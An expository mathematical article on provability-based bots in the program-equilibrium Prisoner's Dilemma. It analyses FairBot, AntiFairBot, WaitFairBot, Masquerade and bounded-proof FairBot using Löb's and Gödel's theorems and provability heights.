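When FairBot plays DefectBot, PA proves DefectBot's move but not FairBot's. When it plays OmegaBot, PA proves neither move, but OmegaBot's rule mentions consistency outright. AntiFairBot causes the same trouble with a rule that mentions only its opponent's move. It is FairBot with the two return values exchanged:

```
AntiFairBot(opponent):
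    if PA proves "opponent(AntiFairBot) = C":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

AntiFairBot defects against opponents that provably cooperate with it and cooperates with everyone else. This is a poor strategy, but its match against FairBot is interesting because FairBot rewards the provable cooperation that AntiFairBot punishes.

### If the bots responded to the truth

Suppose for a moment that the bots could respond to each other's actual moves, so that "PA proves that" in their rules means "it is true that". FairBot would then copy AntiFairBot's move and AntiFairBot would do the opposite of FairBot's, so no pair of moves satisfies both rules:

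| FairBot | AntiFairBot | What the rules require instead |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | AntiFairBot should defect |
| C | D | FairBot should defect |
| D | D | AntiFairBot should cooperate |
| D | C | FairBot should cooperate |

Correcting the wrong move in any row leads to the next row, and correcting the last row leads back to the first.

A pair of moves that satisfied both rules would be a *fixed point*, because applying the rules to it would change nothing. An earlier approach to program equilibrium, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, looks for fixed points of strategies that depend on the opponent's output. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the approach doesn't give an algorithm for choosing a move. FairBot and AntiFairBot would have no fixed point.

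But the real bots respond to proofs, and a sentence can be true without having a proof.

### Both searches fail

Let p be "FairBot(AntiFairBot) = C" and q be "AntiFairBot(FairBot) = C". The two source codes give

p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p

Suppose FairBot finds a proof of q. Then FairBot cooperates, and PA can verify this, so PA proves p. AntiFairBot finds that proof and defects, which PA can also verify. PA therefore proves both q and its negation. So if PA is consistent, FairBot finds no proof of q and defects.

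Suppose AntiFairBot finds a proof of p. If PA is sound, p is true, so FairBot found a proof of q, which we have just seen is impossible. So AntiFairBot's search also fails, and AntiFairBot cooperates.

Both players make their default moves, so the outcome is (D, C), and FairBot gets 5 while AntiFairBot gets 0. FairBot should cooperate in this row of the table above, but its actual rule allows this outcome because there is no proof that AntiFairBot cooperates, even though it does.

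The argument for FairBot's defection needs only the consistency of PA. The argument for AntiFairBot's cooperation assumes that PA is sound, which is more. Working through the equations inside PA shows exactly how much more it needs:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □⊥ → □p | a contradiction implies everything |
| 2 | q → ¬□⊥ | line 1, code of AntiFairBot |
| 3 | □q → □¬□⊥ | line 2, facts 1 and 2 |
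| 4 | □¬□⊥ → □⊥ | Gödel's second theorem, proved inside PA |
| 5 | □q → □⊥ | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □⊥ → □q | a contradiction implies everything |
| 7 | p ↔ □⊥ | lines 5 and 6, code of FairBot |
| 8 | □p ↔ □□⊥ | line 7, facts 1 and 2 |
| 9 | q ↔ ¬□□⊥ | line 8, code of AntiFairBot |

Line 2 is the important one. AntiFairBot cooperates only when its search for a proof fails. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement and the search would succeed, so AntiFairBot's cooperation implies that PA is consistent. A PA proof that AntiFairBot cooperates would therefore give a PA proof of PA's consistency.

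By line 7, FairBot defects if and only if PA is consistent. By line 9, AntiFairBot cooperates if and only if PA does not prove its own inconsistency, or equivalently, PA+1 is consistent.

Some consistent theories prove their own inconsistency. One example is PA plus the false axiom □⊥, which proves that every proof search in it succeeds. When both bots search for proofs in this theory, it therefore proves that FairBot cooperates, and AntiFairBot finds that proof and defects. The theory also proves that AntiFairBot defects. Because it is consistent, it can't also prove that AntiFairBot cooperates, so FairBot defects too. The false axiom thus changes the outcome from (D, C) to (D, D).

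### The same result by heights

The height procedure gives the answer with much less work.

| Height | □q | FairBot's move | □p | AntiFairBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | true | D |
| 1 | false | D | true | D |
| 2 | false | D | false | C |
| 3 | false | D | false | C |

AntiFairBot defects at height 0, so □q is false from height 1 up and FairBot defects at all those heights. At height 1, AntiFairBot still defects because FairBot cooperates at height 0, the only lower height. At height 2, AntiFairBot cooperates because FairBot defects at height 1. Both boxes have the same values at heights 2 and 3, so the calculation ends there.

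FairBot's move is final from height 1 and AntiFairBot's from height 2. PA+1 is therefore the lowest level that proves FairBot's defection, and PA+2 the lowest that proves AntiFairBot's cooperation. (The outcome at height 1 is (D, D), the same as with the false axiom, since PA is consistent at that height but PA+1 is not.)

Here is how AntiFairBot does against all the main bots. Its own move now comes first in each pair.

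| AntiFairBot's opponent | Outcome | Lowest level that proves AntiFairBot's move | Lowest level that proves the opponent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | (D, C) | PA | PA |
| DefectBot | (C, D) | PA+1 | PA |
| FairBot | (C, D) | PA+2 | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot | (C, D) | PA+2 | PA+1 |
| AntiFairBot | (C, C) | PA+1 | PA+1 |

Like FairBot, PrudentBot defects against AntiFairBot, because it needs a PA proof that AntiFairBot cooperates and no such proof exists. AntiFairBot scores 5 against CooperateBot and 0 against DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot.

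### What it means to settle on a fixed point

FairBot and AntiFairBot are both modal agents, so by the uniqueness theorem their equations have exactly one solution, and the moves (D, C) satisfy both rules. AntiFairBot's inventor remarked that pairs like this "can't knowingly settle on a fixed point", which is easy to misread as a claim that no fixed point exists or that the programs fail to reach one. That would be true if the bots responded to each other's actual moves.

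FairBot defects and AntiFairBot cooperates, but PA, the theory in which both players search for proofs, proves neither fact. If PA is sound, it doesn't disprove them either, since they are true. A reasoner limited to the players' axioms therefore can't determine the outcome, even though it is fixed.

Each player still makes a move. In the oracle version that LaVictoire and colleagues describe, FairBot queries the oracle for a proof of q, finds that there is none, and defects. Another program with the same oracle could make the same query and deduce that FairBot defects. But PA proves neither "FairBot defects against AntiFairBot" nor the opposite, so the oracle would return "no" if the program queried either statement directly. FairBot and AntiFairBot both choose their moves by checking whether PA proves a statement about the opponent.

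Giving the players stronger theories does not help. Let FairBot search in PA+m and AntiFairBot in PA+n. The same height calculation, with each bot ignoring the heights below its own level, gives (D, C) for every choice of m and n. FairBot's defection is first provable in PA+(m+1). AntiFairBot's cooperation is first provable in PA+(m+2) or PA+(n+1), whichever is higher. Some examples:

| FairBot searches in | AntiFairBot searches in | Lowest level that proves FairBot's move | Lowest level that proves AntiFairBot's move |
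|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | PA+1 | PA+2 |
| PA | PA+5 | PA+1 | PA+6 |
| PA+5 | PA | PA+6 | PA+7 |

In the middle row, AntiFairBot's theory is strong enough to prove that FairBot defects. But neither player can prove in any row that AntiFairBot cooperates. AntiFairBot's theory cannot prove it because that would mean proving that AntiFairBot's search fails, and hence that the theory is consistent. A stronger FairBot cannot prove it because FairBot would act on the proof and cooperate, PA could verify that it does, and AntiFairBot would find the verification and defect.

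An observer outside the game has no such difficulty, since nothing in the game depends on what the observer proves. PA+2 settles the original pairing completely. The trouble comes when a player has to predict the pairing as part of choosing its own move, as Masquerade does when it tries out simpler programs as masks, and other players then have to predict that player in turn. (Limits on proof length also change the picture, because a player with a much larger budget can check by brute force that the other's search fails.)

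### AntiFairBot against itself

Let g be the sentence "AntiFairBot(AntiFairBot) = C". AntiFairBot cooperates when PA has no proof that its opponent does, and the opponent here is AntiFairBot, so PA proves

g ↔ ¬□g

This is the equation of Gödel's sentence G, which in effect expresses "I am not provable". Two AntiFairBots playing each other are a concrete example. If PA proved g, AntiFairBot would find the proof and defect, making g false. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists, the search fails, and both players cooperate, so the outcome is (C, C).

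The derivation of Gödel's theorem showed that PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□g, and the converse holds because an inconsistent theory proves everything. So g is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means g is true and provable in PA+1 but not in PA.

It doesn't matter whether the two programs are exact copies. Suppose two programmers write AntiFairBots separately, and let A and B be the sentences that each cooperates with the other. Then

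A ↔ ¬□B and B ↔ ¬□A

A and B each imply that PA is consistent, because each requires a proof search to fail. Conversely, suppose PA is consistent. If PA proved B, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So PA does not prove B, and A is true. The same reasoning gives B. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that A, B and ¬□⊥ are equivalent.

If the bots responded to actual moves, the rules A ↔ ¬B and B ↔ ¬A would allow only (C, D) and (D, C), where one bot exploits the other. In fact, both cooperate, because each would exploit the other only if it could prove that the other cooperates, and neither can.

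Two FairBots give Henkin's sentence instead, and the two equations differ by one negation sign:

| | Two FairBots | Two AntiFairBots |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | g ↔ □g | g ↔ ¬□g |
| Kind of sentence | Henkin's | Gödel's |
| Outcome | (C, C) | (C, C) |
| Searches | both succeed | both fail |
| Heights with mutual cooperation | all | 1 and up |
| Lowest level that proves the outcome | PA | PA+1 |
| Payoff for switching to DefectBot | 1 | 5 |

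The moves are the same in both games, but the last row shows why the difference matters to a player. Mutual cooperation between FairBots is a program equilibrium, because a bot that never cooperates with a defector gives no opponent more than the payoff of mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues give this argument for the version with a budget, and it also applies here. Two AntiFairBots get the same 3 points each, but either player could get 5 by submitting DefectBot instead. AntiFairBot would still cooperate, because PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates.

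Duclaux and colleagues draw a related distinction for bots with limited search. Some statements are self-fulfilling, such as "FairBot cooperates with itself", which is true because a search for a proof of it succeeds. Other statements are true only because some search fails, and these are much harder to prove. To show why, Duclaux and colleagues define AntiBot, which searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

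Their AntiBot limits its proof search, but the argument also works without a limit. Suppose PA could prove the failure of every PA search that fails. A proof that AntiBot defects against itself would make it cooperate, so if PA is sound, AntiBot's search fails. By assumption, PA proves this failure and therefore proves that AntiBot defects, which is the proof AntiBot was looking for. So PA cannot prove the failure of every PA search that fails. With unlimited search, "AntiBot defects against itself" is again Gödel's sentence, with the moves exchanged.

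### WaitFairBot and the cost of a true condition

The derivation of FairBot's defection used only one fact about AntiFairBot, that PA proves line 2, q → ¬□⊥. The next five lines follow for any opponent with this property. So FairBot defects against any opponent, even one that cooperates, if PA proves that the opponent's cooperation implies PA's consistency.

One can turn a perfectly good FairBot into such an opponent by adding a condition that is true anyway. This is how WaitFairBot works. Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot_K, for each K, by the rule

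WaitFairBot_K(X) = C ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K) = C)

The condition ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ states that PA+K is consistent. The rest is the rule of a FairBot that searches in PA+K.

The simplest version has K = 0, and its rule reduces to FairBot's rule plus "and PA is consistent". Let p now be "FairBot cooperates with WaitFairBot_0" and q be "WaitFairBot_0 cooperates with FairBot". Then

p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □p

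| Height | □⊥ | □q | FairBot's move | □p | WaitFairBot_0's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | true | D |
| 1 | false | false | D | true | C |
| 2 | false | false | D | false | D |
| 3 | false | false | D | false | D |

FairBot cooperates only at height 0, and WaitFairBot_0 cooperates only at height 1, where its condition first holds. Both defect from height 2 onward, so the real outcome is (D, D). PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, and PA+2 proves that WaitFairBot_0 defects.

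WaitFairBot_0's cooperation is equivalent to the formula □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥. It cooperates only if PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, which is true at height 1 but not in reality.

The condition itself never stops WaitFairBot_0 from cooperating, because PA is consistent. But it makes WaitFairBot_0's cooperation depend on something PA cannot prove, so FairBot's proof search fails, and then WaitFairBot_0's does too.

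A FairBot that searches in PA+1 does cooperate with WaitFairBot_0, because it ignores height 0, the only height where the condition is false. A FairBot that searches in PA+m reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K if and only if m is greater than K, so no single m works for every K.

Barasz and colleagues claim the same of every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, and the earlier argument by heights confirms it. WaitFairBot_K defects against such an agent once K is large enough, so the two never reach mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues present this as an obstacle to defining an optimal modal agent, because an agent with finite predictive power can play badly against a slow enough opponent. CooperateBot scores 3 against every WaitFairBot but 0 against DefectBot.

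Their own proof is only sketched in a footnote. One finds a height n above which the agent X always defects against DefectBot, then uses induction on agents and on the parts of their formulas to show that X defects against WaitFairBot_K for every K above n. The main text claims only that one of the two players defects. The footnote's stronger conclusion, that X itself defects, is false for some modal agents.

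As a counterexample, let X be a bot that cooperates unless PA proves that X's opponent defects against CooperateBot. PA proves this about DefectBot, so X defects against DefectBot at every height. WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if PA+K is consistent. It does cooperate, so PA, if sound, cannot prove that it defects. X therefore cooperates with WaitFairBot_K for every K.

X's cooperation is equivalent to the consistency of PA+(K+1), which PA+K cannot prove. WaitFairBot_K therefore finds no proof that X cooperates, and defects. The outcome is (C, D) for every K, so X does worse than it would under mutual defection.

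## Masquerade: an agent that chooses among masks

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which it could have exploited, and DefectBot never reaches mutual cooperation with anyone. An agent could do better by working out how simple programs like these would fare against its opponent, then playing like the most successful one. Patrick LaVictoire, writing as orthonormal, tried to build such an agent in a series of LessWrong posts in 2012. He called it Masquerade, and the simple programs it tries out are its *masks*.

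He wanted Masquerade to be unexploitable, to defect against DefectBot and CooperateBot, and to cooperate with FairBot and with itself. It had to do so for general reasons, without special rules for particular opponents. Recognising its own source code would not count either, because two programs can behave identically without either being able to prove it.

PrudentBot, which came a year later, is simpler and meets the same goals. Masquerade's first version failed because FairBot cannot prove certain facts about itself, and the repaired version needs proofs in systems as strong as PA+4.

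### From constant masks to conditional ones

Orthonormal started with an agent that imitates the best constant strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it calculates how its opponent would play against CooperateBot and DefectBot, then copies whichever bot would score higher. Two such agents defect against each other, because each calculates that the other would defect against both constant bots, so cooperating would score 0 and defecting would score 1.

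To reach cooperation, the agent needs masks that respond to the opponent. In LaVictoire's next version, a mask tries to prove that its opponent makes a certain move. It has one response if it finds a proof and another if it doesn't. There are eight ways to choose the move and the two responses. Four of them give a constant bot, because both responses are the same. The other four are all bots from earlier sections:

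| The mask looks for a proof that its opponent | Move with a proof | Move without one | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | C | D | FairBot |
| cooperates | D | C | AntiFairBot |
| defects | D | C | MirrorBot |
| defects | C | D | UnfairBot |

A mask of this kind is like an offer. FairBot's offer is "if I can deduce that you cooperate, I will too". Masquerade looks for the offer that gives it the best outcome, and the two programs reach a deal by predicting each other, without exchanging messages.

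```
Masquerade, first version(opponent):
    for each mask:
        look for a proof of both moves in mask against opponent
    best = the mask with the highest provable payoff
    if there is a proof that opponent treats Masquerade as it treats best:
        return the move that best makes against opponent
    else:
        return D
```

### Why Masquerade checks its opponent's reply

TrustingBot is LaVictoire's name for a version that skips the last check and just plays the best mask's move. A program Y can easily exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact source code and defecting against everything else. Against Y, the FairBot mask gets 3, the DefectBot mask gets 1, and no other mask does better than FairBot. TrustingBot therefore cooperates, Y defects, and TrustingBot gets 0. Y's moves against the masks don't affect its own score, because it never actually plays them.

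With the check, Masquerade cannot be exploited as long as the theories it uses are sound. It cooperates only if the mask cooperates in the best provable result and that result is better than mutual defection. Only (C, C) meets both conditions, since cooperating alone gives a payoff of 0. The check then requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with Masquerade itself.

The check also seemed to let two Masquerades cooperate. Each would find that FairBot is the best mask and search for a proof that the other cooperates, which looks like a Löb cycle.

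### Three failures

This argument assumes that both players can prove which mask Masquerade will choose. When LaVictoire tried to write out the proof, he found three obstacles.

Against FairBot, Masquerade's FairBot and CooperateBot masks both get 3. But Masquerade picks the best provable result, so to prove that Masquerade cooperates, FairBot must prove that no mask gets 5 by exploiting it. FairBot cannot prove that it is unexploitable. LaVictoire considered letting Masquerade search through the masks in a weaker theory than the one FairBot uses. FairBot could then prove that the search finds no way to exploit it, and the two would cooperate. But two Masquerades would still fail to cooperate with each other, because the weaker theory cannot prove that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot.

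Another idea was to have programs act on the first proof they find. A theory can prove that a particular proof comes first in a fixed order by checking the finitely many texts before it, so it doesn't have to prove that an endless search fails. This works only if every search finds a proof, but when AntiFairBot plays FairBot, neither can prove the outcome. Masquerade therefore needs a stronger theory than FairBot's to rule out that the AntiFairBot mask exploits FairBot, even though that mask actually gets 0.

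Masquerade could leave out AntiFairBot, since it isn't the best mask against any realistic opponent. But it needs at least DefectBot, to exploit CooperateBot, and FairBot, to reach mutual cooperation. FairBot would then have to prove that the DefectBot mask doesn't exploit it. To do so, it must prove that it defects against DefectBot, and PA is too weak to prove this.

LaVictoire concluded that the approach had failed and published the obstacles in case someone else could use them. The discussion that followed led him to a way to fix it.

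### A FairBot that looks for both moves

The repair begins with a new FairBot. The original looks only for proofs of cooperation, so it can defect only after its whole search fails. LaVictoire's replacement also looks for proofs of defection and acts on the first proof of either kind:

```
TwoSidedFairBot(opponent):
    for i = 0, 1, ..., N-1:
        if PA+i proves "opponent(TwoSidedFairBot) = C":
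            return C
        if PA+i proves "opponent(TwoSidedFairBot) = D":
            return D
    return D
```

N is a fixed number of levels. The proofs can have any length, so the bot again needs an oracle. F stands for the two-sided FairBot and M for Masquerade.

PA proves that DefectBot defects, so F returns D at the first level unless PA also proves that DefectBot cooperates. That would make PA inconsistent, and PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. PA+1 therefore proves that F defects against DefectBot, however large N is. For a one-sided FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+5, the lowest level that proves it defects against DefectBot is PA+6.

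The loop makes F act at the lowest level that settles its opponent's move, which keeps F's own move provable at a low level too. Since PA+(N−1) proves everything the lower levels prove, a single pair of tests in PA+(N−1) would give the same move against DefectBot. But the lowest level that proves this move would then be PA+N, because PA+(N−1) can't prove its own consistency.

### Why F tests for cooperation first

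F first tests whether PA proves that F's opponent cooperates. If there is a proof, F cooperates without running any other test, and PA can prove this implication from F's code. For two such bots, the implications form a Löb cycle, so PA proves that both cooperate.

If each level tested for defection first, the Löb cycle would run through defection instead, as with two MirrorBots, and PA would prove that both bots defect. LaVictoire first considered searching for both kinds of proof at once, but he saw that the outcome of self-play would then depend on the order of the proofs, so he fixed the order of the tests.

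A cooperation-first bot and a defection-first bot with the same N defect against each other for a different reason. At heights 0 to N, the first plays C, D, C, D and so on, while the second plays the opposite. Neither finds a proof of the other's move, so both defect by default. Proving the whole outcome requires PA+(N+1), two levels above the strongest theory they search.

F can also reach mutual cooperation with AntiFairBot, which the original FairBot cannot. The original defects whatever theory it searches, because PA can verify that it would act on a proof that AntiFairBot cooperates. PA cannot verify this for F, because F might already have found a proof of defection at a lower level. With N at least 3, F finds a proof in PA+2 that AntiFairBot cooperates, and the outcome is (C, C).

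### The repaired Masquerade

The repaired version keeps only DefectBot and F as masks. Like F, it searches the levels in order and acts on the first proof.

```
Result(mask, opponent):
    for i = 0, 1, ..., N-1:
        for each pair of moves (j, k), starting with (C, C):
            if PA+i proves "mask(opponent) = j and opponent(mask) = k":
                return (j, k)
    return nothing

Masquerade(opponent):
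    best = nothing
    for mask in DefectBot, TwoSidedFairBot:
        if Result(mask, opponent) pays the mask more than best:
            best = Result(mask, opponent)
    if best pays the mask more than (D, D):
        (j, k) = best
        for i = 0, 1, ..., N-1:
            if PA+i proves "opponent(Masquerade) = k":
                return j
    return D
```

Any result has a higher payoff than "nothing". If j is D, Masquerade defects whether or not the final check succeeds, so the check matters only when the best result is (C, C).

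If all the theories are sound, Masquerade cooperates with an opponent exactly when its searches

- find a proof that F and the opponent cooperate with each other,
- find a proof that the opponent cooperates with Masquerade, and
- find no proof that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

PrudentBot has no condition about F. It requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, whereas Masquerade only requires that it find no proof that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

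### The proof that two Masquerades cooperate

orthonormal's proof works up the ladder from the masks to Masquerade. It first determines what Masquerade's searches return when the masks play each other:

| Mask | Opponent | Result | Provable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | DefectBot | (D, D) | PA+1 |
| DefectBot | F | (D, D) | PA+2 |
| F | DefectBot | (D, D) | PA+2 |
| F | F | (C, C) | PA |

The search returns the first pair it can prove, so a proof of its result must also rule out every earlier pair. PA is enough for F against F, because (C, C) is the first pair the search tries. For DefectBot against itself, PA+1 is needed to rule out a PA proof of some other pair. F's defection against DefectBot is provable only from PA+1, so the search first finds (D, D) in PA+1, and PA+2 is needed to rule out a different result in PA or PA+1.

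The proof then turns to Masquerade itself:

1. **PA+3 proves that M defects against DefectBot.** Both masks get (D, D), which is no better than Masquerade's default, so it defects without reaching the final check.
2. **PA+3 proves that M and F cooperate with each other.** The DefectBot mask gets 1 and the F mask gets 3, so Masquerade reaches its check looking for a proof that F cooperates with it. F is looking for a proof that Masquerade cooperates. This gives a Löb cycle in PA+3.
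3. **PA+4 proves that two Masquerades cooperate.** The first two steps, together with the consistency of PA+3, let PA+4 prove that each Masquerade gets (D, D) from the DefectBot mask and (C, C) from the F mask. Each then looks for a proof that the other cooperates, which gives a Löb cycle in PA+4.

### A gap in the second step

The Löb cycle between M and F requires a proof in PA+3 that F cooperates if PA+3 proves that M cooperates. But F acts on the first proof it finds, which may be a proof in PA, PA+1 or PA+2 that M defects. A reader asked how PA+3 could rule this out. Proofs of both moves would make PA+3 inconsistent, but a proof in PA+3 cannot assume that PA+3 is consistent. The same problem had stopped LaVictoire's earlier attempt at a repair.

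Benja Fallenstein, later a co-author of LaVictoire's, showed that PA+3 can rule it out. The argument takes place inside PA+3:

1. Suppose PA+3 proves that M cooperates with F, but F defects against M. F must have found an earlier proof, so PA+2 proves that M defects against F.
2. PA+2 is consistent, by an axiom of PA+3, so M really does defect against F.
3. M reaches its final check looking for a proof that F cooperates. Since M defects, no theory it searches contains such a proof, and in particular PA+3 doesn't.
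4. An inconsistent theory would prove everything, so PA+3 is consistent.
5. But PA+3 proves that M cooperates with F, by assumption, and also that M defects, because PA+2 does. This is a contradiction.

A consistent theory can prove false statements, but in step 2, PA+2 cannot falsely prove "M defects against F" if it is consistent. The statement amounts to saying that M's final search fails. If the search succeeded, PA could verify the proof it found, and PA+2 would then prove both that M cooperates and that it defects.

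orthonormal worked through the argument and accepted it.

### The same results by heights

Masquerade and F are modal agents, so the height procedure can check these results and find the lowest level for each. A proof search in PA+i skips the heights below i, so at height i or lower it succeeds for any statement.

The table for Masquerade against F, with N = 5, gives the mask's move first in each result:

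| Height | Result for the DefectBot mask | Result for the F mask | M's move | F's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (C, C) | (C, C) | C | C |
| 1 | (D, C) | (C, C) | D | C |
| 2 | (D, D) | (C, C) | C | D |
| 3 | (D, D) | (C, C) | C | C |
| 4 | (D, D) | (C, C) | C | C |

At height 1, the DefectBot mask appears to exploit F, because F cooperates with DefectBot at height 0, so Masquerade defects. F responds at height 2, where PA+1 counts as proving that Masquerade defects. By then Masquerade is cooperating again, because the DefectBot mask no longer gets a payoff of 5. At height 3, F finds a proof in PA+2 that Masquerade cooperates, and both cooperate from there on.

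Two Masquerades take longer to settle, because their F masks have to get through these changes first:

| Height | Result for the DefectBot mask | Result for the F mask | Each M's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (C, C) | (C, C) | C |
| 1 | (D, C) | (C, C) | D |
| 2 | (D, D) | (C, D) | D |
| 3 | (D, D) | (D, C) | D |
| 4 | (D, D) | (C, C) | C |
| 5 | (D, D) | (C, C) | C |

At height 3, the F mask seems to exploit the other Masquerade, because F defects and Masquerade cooperates at height 2 of the previous table. At height 4, the F mask gets (C, C), and the final check determines the move. The opponent defected at heights 1 to 3, so the check fails in PA through PA+3. It succeeds in PA+4, where heights below 4 don't count, and continues to succeed there at every later height.

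The result therefore requires a search of at least five levels, PA to PA+4. With N = 4, the check would have no level unaffected by the earlier defections, and two Masquerades would defect against each other. LaVictoire's requirement that N be greater than 4 is exactly right. A larger N changes none of the moves in these tables.

Some of his levels are higher than necessary:

| Statement | Level in LaVictoire's proof | Lowest level |
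|---|---|---|
| F defects against DefectBot | PA+1 | PA+1 |
| F cooperates with F | PA | PA |
| M defects against DefectBot | PA+3 | PA+1 |
| M cooperates with F | PA+3 | PA+2 |
| F cooperates with M | PA+3 | PA+3 |
| M cooperates with M | PA+4 | PA+4 |

His proof that Masquerade defects against DefectBot first establishes the exact result for each mask, which is more than it needs. PA+1 cannot rule out that the search returns (C, D) for the F mask, but it can prove that DefectBot defects in any result the search returns. No mask can then get more than 1, so Masquerade defects.

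A reader worried that adding CooperateBot as a third mask would stop two Masquerades from cooperating. LaVictoire replied that each would detect that the other exploits the CooperateBot mask, and would therefore choose F. He had left that mask out only to keep the proof short. Adding it does not change any level in the last table.

### How Masquerade does against other bots

With N = 5, Masquerade gets these results, with its own move first:

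| Masquerade's opponent | Outcome | Lowest level that proves M's move | Lowest level that proves the opponent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | (D, C) | PA+1 | PA |
| DefectBot | (D, D) | PA+1 | PA |
| F | (C, C) | PA+2 | PA+3 |
| Masquerade | (C, C) | PA+4 | PA+4 |
| AntiFairBot | (D, C) | PA+1 | PA+2 |
| FairBot | (D, D) | PA+5 | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot | (D, D) | PA+5 | PA+2 |

Masquerade meets all of LaVictoire's goals only if "FairBot" means the two-sided version. In the post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues, he notes that Masquerade does not cooperate with the original FairBot. That version cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will, and PA cannot prove this of Masquerade because PA can't rule out that the DefectBot mask exploits FairBot. PrudentBot defects against Masquerade for the same reason. The original FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with F,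 whose first test is for a PA proof of cooperation.

Even two Masquerades may fail to cooperate if they use different axioms. A reader asked what would happen if one used set theory instead of the ladder above PA. LaVictoire didn't know, but he thought each would at least need later searches strong enough to answer questions about the other's earlier searches.

### A shorter rival

Another reader suggested that a much simpler program might do the same job. OpportunisticBot first makes a short search for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it makes a much longer search for a proof of the same statement, and cooperates if it finds one. Two copies cooperate with each other. Neither copy's short search can succeed, and the longer searches can verify this by checking every short proof. The longer searches then succeed through a Löb cycle.

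LaVictoire replied with SlowCooperateBot, which defects if PA+1 proves that 2 + 2 = 3 and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates in practice, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1. OpportunisticBot's short search misses the proof but its longer search finds it, so OpportunisticBot cooperates and gets 3. Masquerade finds that the DefectBot mask gets 5, so it defects. LaVictoire disliked that OpportunisticBot could do worse by searching further, since it would have defected if its longer search had stopped sooner.

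The reader answered with SlowFairBot, which delays similarly and then plays like FairBot. OpportunisticBot could cooperate with it if its two searches had suitable limits, but LaVictoire conceded that Masquerade as written would end in mutual defection. He suggested ending the search through the masks at a lower level than the final check, which would help against a particular SlowFairBot, but no choice of levels works against all of them. Masquerade is a modal agent that defects against DefectBot, so it also fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough.

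### StupidBot

LaVictoire wanted to show that Masquerade was optimal in some sense, and proposed a test based on *regret*. A programmer regrets a program's play against an opponent if a special rule for that one opponent would have improved the result. He excluded cases where a third party would punish the program for the special rule, and cases where searching at higher levels would have solved the problem anyway. He hoped Masquerade would give its programmer no other regrets, but then found a counterexample.

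StupidBot cooperates with X if and only if PA+4 proves that X cooperates with F, regardless of how X treats StupidBot. Masquerade provably cooperates with F, so StupidBot cooperates with Masquerade. Masquerade could get 5 by defecting, but it cooperates and gets 3.

Masquerade misses this because it only considers playing like DefectBot or like F. StupidBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with F, so F looks like the best mask. The final check shows that StupidBot cooperates with Masquerade too, but doesn't test whether StupidBot would still cooperate if Masquerade defected.

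PrudentBot exploits StupidBot, but only by luck. PrudentBot provably cooperates with F, so StupidBot cooperates with PrudentBot. PrudentBot then checks whether PA+1 proves that StupidBot defects against DefectBot. StupidBot does defect, but proving it takes at least PA+5, so the check fails and PrudentBot defects. A PrudentBot that ran this check in PA+5 would cooperate with StupidBot and get only 3.

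StupidBot closely resembles JustBot, which Barasz and colleagues later used to make a similar point. JustBot looks for a PA proof about the original FairBot, whereas StupidBot looks for a PA+4 proof about F.

LaVictoire wondered whether a further change to Masquerade could remove the StupidBot problem, but he was not sure that any agent could pass his test. Another reader doubted that one could. They suspected, but had not proved, that every program has some opponent against which a special rule would help, so people could keep improving programs forever without reaching a best one.

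### Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma

LaVictoire intended Masquerade to work for any payoff table. The general version would use every constant strategy as a mask, along with every deal of FairBot's form. In such a deal, the threat is a Nash equilibrium, which the mask plays by default, and the reward is another outcome that both players prefer. Masquerade would search for proofs that the opponent accepts one of these deals, moving up the ladder as before.

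He planned to adapt his proof to this version but had not yet done so, and he expected difficulties with bargaining. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (C, C) is the only pair of moves that both players prefer to mutual defection, so there is only one deal to find. Other games may have several, and the players may disagree about which is best. Orthonormal had already noted that two agents of this kind can fail to reach any deal if each insists on its favourite, even when both would accept a compromise. Barasz and colleagues still list such games as an open problem. A more complicated game becomes a coordination or bargaining problem when programs like FairBot and PrudentBot play it, and their rules don't determine which deal they should choose.

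## FairBot with a limit on proof length

FairBot_k, the version of FairBot with budget k, always halts because it reads only texts of at most k symbols:

```
FairBot_k(opponent):
    for each text of at most k symbols:
        if the text is a PA proof of "opponent(FairBot_k) = C":
            return C
    return D
```

If PA is consistent, FairBot_k is safe against every opponent that halts. Suppose PA proved that Y cooperates with FairBot_k when Y defects. Y's computation is finite, so writing out its steps would give a PA proof that Y defects, and PA would be inconsistent.

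If k is very small, FairBot_k defects against everyone, even CooperateBot. The sentence "CooperateBot(FairBot_k) = C" contains the code of FairBot_k, and if that sentence is longer than k symbols, no proof of it can fit within the limit. Increasing k adds only a few digits to the sentence, so a large enough k solves this problem.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other once k is large enough, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A journal version followed in 2019. In 2026, an AI model found a gap in the published proof, but the cooperation result still holds.

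### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over directly

Let □_k φ be the sentence "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Replacing □ with □_k in Löb's theorem would give "if PA proves □_k φ → φ, then PA proves φ". This is false for every sentence φ that PA does not prove.

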